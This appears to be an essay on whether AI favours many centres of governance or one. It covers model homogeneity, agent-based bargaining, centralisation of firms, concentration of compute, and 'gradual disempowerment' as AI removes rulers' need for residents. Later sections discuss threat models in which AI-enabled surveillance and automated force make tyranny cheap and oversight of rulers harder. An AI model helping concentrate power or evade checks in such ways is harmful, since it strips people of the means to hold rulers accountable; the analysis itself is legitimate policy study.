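Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A town council that checks one company's model against another's may therefore put too much trust in their agreement.

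Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. Using a model can also change how people write. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to some of 118 Indian and American participants, and the suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American styles.

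Shared advice would also interfere with the process Millidge relies on. If all ten towns ask the same model which trade to follow and it recommends farming to each, they earn 2 each instead of 5. The mixture recovers only if the towns decide independently, or if the model bases its advice to each town on its advice to the others, in which case it is planning their economies. Models do differ in some respects. Luna and Sol, for example, exploited members at different rates. But if communities differed only because they had bought different models, the differences would come from the AI companies rather than the residents.

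A crowd of AI agents can look more varied than it is. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, registered more than a million of them within days, and they produced a draft constitution and a parody religion. As elsiejang1 points out, most were copies of one model running on the same software, so their culture may have been one model's habits repeated many times.

Communities could instead adapt a model to themselves. Joseph Suh and colleagues (2025) trained models on survey answers from particular groups of Americans, which narrowed the gap between the opinions the models predicted and the ones people gave by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. Developers usually teach a model what people prefer by showing them several of its answers and recording their choice. Zhang and colleagues found that if the answers are nearly the same, people can't choose the one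 they would have wanted. Asking the model for different answers worked better, and the team used this method to collect about 200,000 comparisons.

These results are encouraging for differences between communities, but less so for differences within them, because a model trained on what most members say may confidently give a dissenter the majority's answer. Predicting survey answers is also much easier than giving good advice on a question the community has never faced. On such questions, an adapted model may fall back on the assumptions it shares with the other models.

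### A floor under competition

A floor is a common minimum that competitors may not go below. It can stop a race to the bottom, but it also removes some differences. A minimum tax protects a town that wants good public services, but it also prevents a neighbouring town from choosing lower taxes and fewer services. A floor meant to keep communities different would have to let each community choose its own customs and protect its ability to keep them when they put it at a competitive disadvantage. States that wanted to limit credit-card interest, for example, needed the power to apply their own rules to banks lending to their residents.

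In 2019 Kansas and Missouri tried to limit their competition for firms on their own, by agreeing to stop paying firms to move across the state line within the Kansas City area. In December 2025 Kansas nevertheless won the Kansas City Chiefs football team from Missouri with an offer of public money towards a new stadium.

The global minimum tax is better designed. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. If a country charges only 5%, other countries where the company operates can collect the missing 10%, so the low-tax country gives up revenue and gains no advantage. This requires no world authority, because each country that collects the difference gains revenue. But the arrangement is weak against its most powerful member. In January 2026, after pressure from the United States, the participating countries agreed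 to exempt companies with American parents from its main rules.

Outsiders don't profit from protecting a neighbour's Sabbath, so a floor under costly customs needs another source of support. One option is to give poorer communities enough income to afford being different, which would restore the plenty that Alexander counts as a restraint on competition. Quebec has required most children of immigrants to attend French schools since 1977, and most now do. The law cost the province business, and the insurer Sun Life cited it as a reason for moving its head office from Montreal to Toronto. Canada's federal government pays poorer provinces so that they can offer services comparable to those elsewhere, and Quebec receives about half of the money. These payments make the law easier to afford, though they aren't a reward for speaking French and Quebec might have kept the law without them.

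Canada's equalization payments to poorer provinces come from federal taxes, which people in richer provinces pay too. In a 2021 referendum, about 62% of voters in oil-rich Alberta supported removing the commitment to these payments from the constitution. The payments continued because Alberta can't withdraw from them on its own.

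## Does AI favour many centres or one?

Sorting among jurisdictions, shared fisheries and federations all developed when bargaining was slow, local knowledge was hard to pass on, and rulers needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI may change each of these conditions. Faster bargaining would help many centres cooperate without an enforcer, but easier transfer of knowledge would help a single centre govern well. If rulers stop needing people, residents lose a source of power over any ruler, local or central.

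### Bargaining by AI agents

Krier thinks governments make many of their rules because private deals are too hard to arrange. The parents of a child with asthma can't find every truck that uses their street, agree a price with each driver and check that everyone has paid. So the council either bans trucks or lets them all in. Krier expects a personal AI agent to handle such deals in a fraction of a second. The family's agent would broadcast a price for entering the street, and a truck's agent would compare this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. A neighbour in labour would pass free, because the other agents would drop their prices for her.

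Krier's next example is harder because a single resident can block a deal that suits everyone else. A developer wants to put up an ugly building and must find a price every nearby homeowner will accept. To discourage absurd demands, Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the smallest payment she would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same price, so Krier thinks nobody gains by exaggerating.

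Suppose there are ten homeowners. Nine would accept 10 each, and the tenth, who loves her view, would accept 30. The developer expects to gain 200, so a deal could leave everybody better off. The result depends on how the club shares out the money.

| How the club pays | Total it asks for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the highest minimum, 30 | 300 | The developer walks away |
| Everyone gets an equal share of the combined minimums | 120 | The tenth owner gets 12 and is 18 worse off |
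| Everyone gets the minimum they entered | 120 if all are honest | Each owner can gain by exaggerating |

When everyone receives the highest minimum, an owner who would accept 10 gains nothing by entering 20, because the payment stays at 30. But anyone who enters more than 30 raises the payment for the whole club. If the developer were willing to pay 400, any one of the ten could enter 40, and all ten would get 40.

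Faster agents don't remove this difficulty, which arises because only the owners know the least they would accept. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent and each person's valuation is private, the chance of reaching a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows.

Krier therefore adds two stronger measures. People who keep naming very high prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee, set as a percentage of the price they name. Any group that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose out, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. AI agents would work out these scattered losses and handle the payments.

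A homeowner who claims 500 to extort money pays the same fee as one who truly wouldn't sell for less, and a community that won't let anyone build on its burial ground at any price would pay most of all. Krier would settle some questions, including neighbourhood character, by equal votes instead of prices. But the dispute over the ugly building is also about neighbourhood character, so somebody has to decide which method applies.

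Making people pay for a veto also changes who owns what. At first the homeowners have a right to stop the building, and the developer has to buy that right from them. After the change, the homeowners have to compensate the tenants if they refuse. A voluntary club can't impose this requirement on an owner who never joined, so a public authority would have to.

Some harms are hard to prevent by bargaining, even when the parties can talk easily. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that each replace workers with AI and so reduce the spending other firms rely on. All of them might gain from holding back, but each still gains by automating, and none can check how far its rivals have gone. The paper concludes that the obstacle to restraint is the firms' incentives, not the difficulty of making deals.

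Researchers have started to test how well AI agents write contracts for themselves. Some economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which agents lower the cost of making deals so much that people make far more of them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes contracting by agents that negotiate and carry out their own terms as largely unexplored, and tests whether self-interested agents can cooperate this way.

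### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier wants the state to stop planning and become a "framework guarantor" that still defines and enforces property rights, contract law, criminal law and constitutional rights. If a trucking company agreed to the clean air fee and then refused to pay, a court would have to make it pay. The state would also protect people from foreign armies and terrorists. It would ban some acts outright, such as releasing an engineered pathogen, because agents can't price a pandemic the way they can price diesel fumes, and someone who wants to cause one isn't trying to bargain. Krier criticises people who think AI lets us do without a state.

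The state also has to settle who starts with which rights. People must know whether they have a right to make noise or a right to quiet before anyone can sell that right. Krier concedes that the initial allocation affects who ends up rich, and that a poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute his land simply because he needs cash. He would begin with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established and leave changes to democratic politics.

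That answer works within one country. Villagers upstream may believe they own the rain that falls on their land, while those downstream believe they own the river's natural flow. If the two communities share no courts, easy bargaining can't begin until they agree who should pay whom. Krier hopes that agents might one day help with disputes between states, but he doesn't explain who would guarantee the framework for settling them.

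Krier also acknowledges a problem raised by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Nobody outside the state can make it keep a contract, so it can promise not to exploit its power and then break its word, as Próspera's investors accuse Honduras of doing. Krier replies that public records of what everything is worth would make theft and bribery more embarrassing, and that automated audits could catch corruption. These remedies depend on officials having reason to fear citizens, and automation may give them less.

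### When a centre can know what local people know

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread among millions of people and much of it is hard to write down. Krier uses this argument against central control of AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, think AI will weaken the argument.

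They model a business with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. The people involved make investments that no contract can fully specify. A café manager might spend months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She will put in more effort if she owns the café, because she keeps it if she and the chain fall out. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them.

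The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times as much an extra unit of effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together. The second, α, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could obtain by herself. With two managers, central ownership is sure to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, for example, this condition holds when λ is above 1.6.

This calculation assumes that headquarters can use what the managers know. If their knowledge can't be transferred, a café is worthless to headquarters without its manager, so owning several of them brings no gain from coordination. The managers should then own their cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. AI undermines it through two channels:

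- Codifying knowledge: AI can turn sales records, conversations and the habits of skilled workers into data that headquarters can store and copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to Walmart, which can now learn about local tastes from its tills.
- Processing knowledge: one person can think about only so much at once, so even a headquarters with all the data has had to leave most decisions to others. AI raises that limit.

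For the processing channel, suppose headquarters can follow K of N cafés. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). The table applies this condition to 100 cafés, again with α at 0.2.

| Cafés headquarters can follow | How many times more valuable coordination must make effort |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

A headquarters that can follow only ten of 100 cafés needs implausibly large gains from coordination to justify owning them all, while one that can follow all 100 needs a gain of just over 20%.

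Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they think the early evidence mostly fits. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff began deciding what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have more than 40%. Across the private sector, the share held by an industry's four largest firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

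This evidence concerns older computing, and a large firm may still leave many decisions to its branches. Mergers and changes in competition policy could also explain some of the trend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss forces that favour decentralisation. People may keep an advantage over AI in rare situations and in reading faces and voices. Signals take time to travel, so a drone in combat or a lander on Mars has to make some decisions itself. Laws may require a human judge or doctor, and many people may want one anyway. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to copy, a local manager with a good AI system may no longer need headquarters. They still expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a great deal.

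*The Headless Firm* (2026) puts more weight on work moving out of firms. Firms exist partly because finding suppliers, negotiating with them and enforcing contracts is expensive. If AI agents make this cheap, firms can buy more from one another and do less themselves, so the efficient size of a firm may shrink. The effect would be uneven, because firms depend on record systems that are costly to replace. The disagreement with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is therefore largely about whether AI cuts coordination costs more within organisations or between them. Nobody has yet measured this for advanced AI.

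The café model leaves out disagreement about values. Everyone in it cares about the chain's total earnings and argues only over shares. A strict religious village and a secular city have no common total to maximise. A central AI system might learn exactly how the village wants to educate its children and still teach them something else.

AI weakens the argument that a centre can't know what local people want, but not the argument that a centre may not care. Laukkonen and colleagues rely partly on the first. AI also weakens the economic case for federalism. Oates's comparison assumed that a central government would provide the same services everywhere, but a well-informed centre could give each town what suits it. People would then have to defend local self-government mainly as a protection against power.

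### Many users, few producers

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, a 2026 essay by Alex Chalmers, separates the use of AI from its production. Chalmers thinks many institutions can govern the use of AI. Cancer doctors learn how an AI tool performs by treating patients with it, so their professional bodies know things that a central regulator can't know in advance. A licensing body can refuse to certify clinics that rely on unsafe tools, an insurer can charge them more, and a hospital can refuse to buy. An AI company then has to satisfy many institutions, not just one regulator.

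Chalmers doesn't think these checks can spread out production, because a few companies control the most powerful models. He also rejects the alternative of communities building their own small models. Somebody would have to pay for the computers, set common standards, settle disputes over data and protect the project from richer competitors, and he doubts that communities could do this by voluntary agreement. He leaves the security of the most advanced models and limits on dangerous capabilities to governments.

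The figures on who produces AI models are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at or near the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no company has recently kept a long lead. In late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models within four weeks of one another. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about three months on average.

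Ownership of computing power is much more concentrated. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power, up from 40% in 2019. About three quarters of the surveyed computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so the shares are rough.

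Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold every year. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power therefore has about as much as the leader had three years ago. Downloadable models have trailed the leading ones by much less than three years, partly because followers can copy methods and because large companies, some of them Chinese, release their models, though they could stop doing so.

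A community can therefore run a strong model without asking permission, but it can't easily make one. This gives it some independence from the leading companies, as long as someone keeps publishing strong models. Published models may also spread a dangerous ability to thousands of communities within months of its first appearance, leaving little time to prepare a defence.

The institutions Chalmers relies on also have power only while AI companies need their business. A national health service can make a company change its product, but a town of 5,000 probably can't. And a profession may call a tool unsafe because the tool threatens its members' jobs.

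### Rulers who no longer need residents

Companies that can do without a customer resemble rulers who can do without a resident. In the model of rulers and members, a ruler treated people decently only when he would lose more from a person leaving than he would gain from exploiting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dependence in whole countries. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which helps explain why they built schools and extended political rights. Even dictators have needed people to staff their police. Kulveit and colleagues think that if AI does this work instead, governments could drift away from serving people without any AI system seizing power.

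Suppose a town collects 10 a year in taxes from a resident and spends 7 on her services. If she leaves, the town loses 3. After automation her wages fall, and she pays only 4.

| | Taxes she pays | Grant she brings | Cost of her services | What the town loses if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| After automation | 4 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| After automation, with a grant that follows her | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

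Once a town saves money when a resident leaves, her threat to leave gives her no power over its ruler. The ruler might even cut services to drive people like her away. Other towns would have the same reason to refuse her, so she would also lose her chance of finding a better ruler.

Rulers might also stop needing people's savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) sets out a theory of when automation can fund its own expansion without money from workers.

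But automation may not make governments richer. According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a study of the European Union, automation raises the economy's value added by 12% in the main scenario but shifts income towards capital, which governments tax more lightly than work. The lost tax outweighs the savings from automating public services, so further automation of the public sector strains budgets in all but two member states. If foreign investors own all the new machines, even more of the income goes untaxed. The model leaves out job losses, which would probably strain budgets further.

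Communities that own or can tax the machines might therefore stop depending on their residents. Others might lose their revenue and come to depend on whoever owns the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, as a warning. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, claims that most people in oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say. Oil money there seems to have reduced people's political power more than their material comfort.

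*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) offers Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a national fund, as a counterexample, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported no such effect in 2011. The safest conclusion is that people should secure their rights before the government stops needing their money.

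### Would people really let this happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an informal reply posted online, accepts that governments would lose their reason to look after citizens. But it predicts that power would pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials, so humanity as a whole would not lose it. Some people would still own the machines and receive the income, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned. The reply guesses that all of humanity losing power while AI systems behave as intended is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not behave as intended.

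This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose control, but it is little help to someone who wants to leave a bad community, because she would be just as powerless under a few dozen owners as under a system nobody controlled.

The reply also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and to use better AI against it. But people may become less able to respond in the meantime. *Position* argues for passing taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to care.

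Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people interpret events, organise and fight back, often before the feared event arrives. A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money, while a widely believed warning about AI might lead people to prevent the danger.

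The 2023 Hollywood screenwriters' strike gives this view some support. After nearly five months, the writers won limits on how studios could use AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed them, so this also supports Kulveit and colleagues' account of where people's power comes from. Resistance seems most likely to work early, and its gains seem most likely to last if people turn them into laws or property that don't depend on their labour.

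### What communities would compete for

If communities no longer wanted workers, they would still want data centres, power stations, minerals and wealthy residents. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres and draws a large part of its local taxes from them. This revenue has helped the county lower its property tax rate. Its residents have kept their votes, but state and federal law protect those votes whether or not the county needs its residents.

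Competition for data centres could also hurt the people nearby. A company choosing a site cares about cheap electricity, land and quick permits, not schools. A town that spent more on schools and less on power lines would be less attractive to the company, so competition might push towns away from what their residents want.

Whether communities still compete for ordinary people may depend on who owns the machines. Widespread automation could create the world Tiebout imagined, in which everybody lives on dividends. If people owned shares in the machines, they would keep that income when they moved, and communities that could tax it would have a reason to attract them.

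The result is different if the ruler owns the shares and pays people an allowance. Alaska has paid a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but only to residents, and the state's politicians have often reduced the amount. If most people in a community lived on such a payment, they would lose nearly all their income by leaving.

A grant that follows each resident, as in the table above, would give towns a reason to want people again. A central authority would have to tax machine owners everywhere and pay each town according to its population. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution only moves the danger. People who live on payments from a central authority have less power over it, and it has more power over them. An authority strong enough to protect people from their local rulers could also punish a town by stopping its money.

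### Cheap surveillance and automated force

Rulers have also depended on people to do their policing and fighting. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't badly mistreat the population its police and soldiers come from without risking a revolt, and that individual officers can refuse an order. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the security forces did not open fire. A month later the government opened the Berlin Wall.

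East Germany employed about 91,000 full-time secret police officers, or one for every 180 people. At the same rate, the ruler of a community of 5,000 would need about 28 officers, would have to pay them well, and would worry about their loyalty. If Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person a year for constant AI surveillance held at that scale, the ruler could watch everybody for $700,000 a year. Automated border guards also wouldn't let relatives through, as human guards might. AI could therefore make tyranny practical in communities that were once too small or poor to sustain it.

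When a ruler has AI surveillance and machines that enforce orders, an outside guarantor of the right to leave becomes more necessary but harder to provide. A ruler who can read every message will learn about an escape plan before the guarantor does. The guarantor would need better surveillance than the ruler and enough force to defeat the ruler's machines. It could then use both against any community it disliked, and its own machines would be no more likely to refuse an order than the ruler's.

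A federation could require human officers in its forces so that someone could still refuse orders. But Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on people for defence to fall behind those that don't. The rule would probably last only if the federation's rivals adopted it too and let outsiders check that they kept to it.
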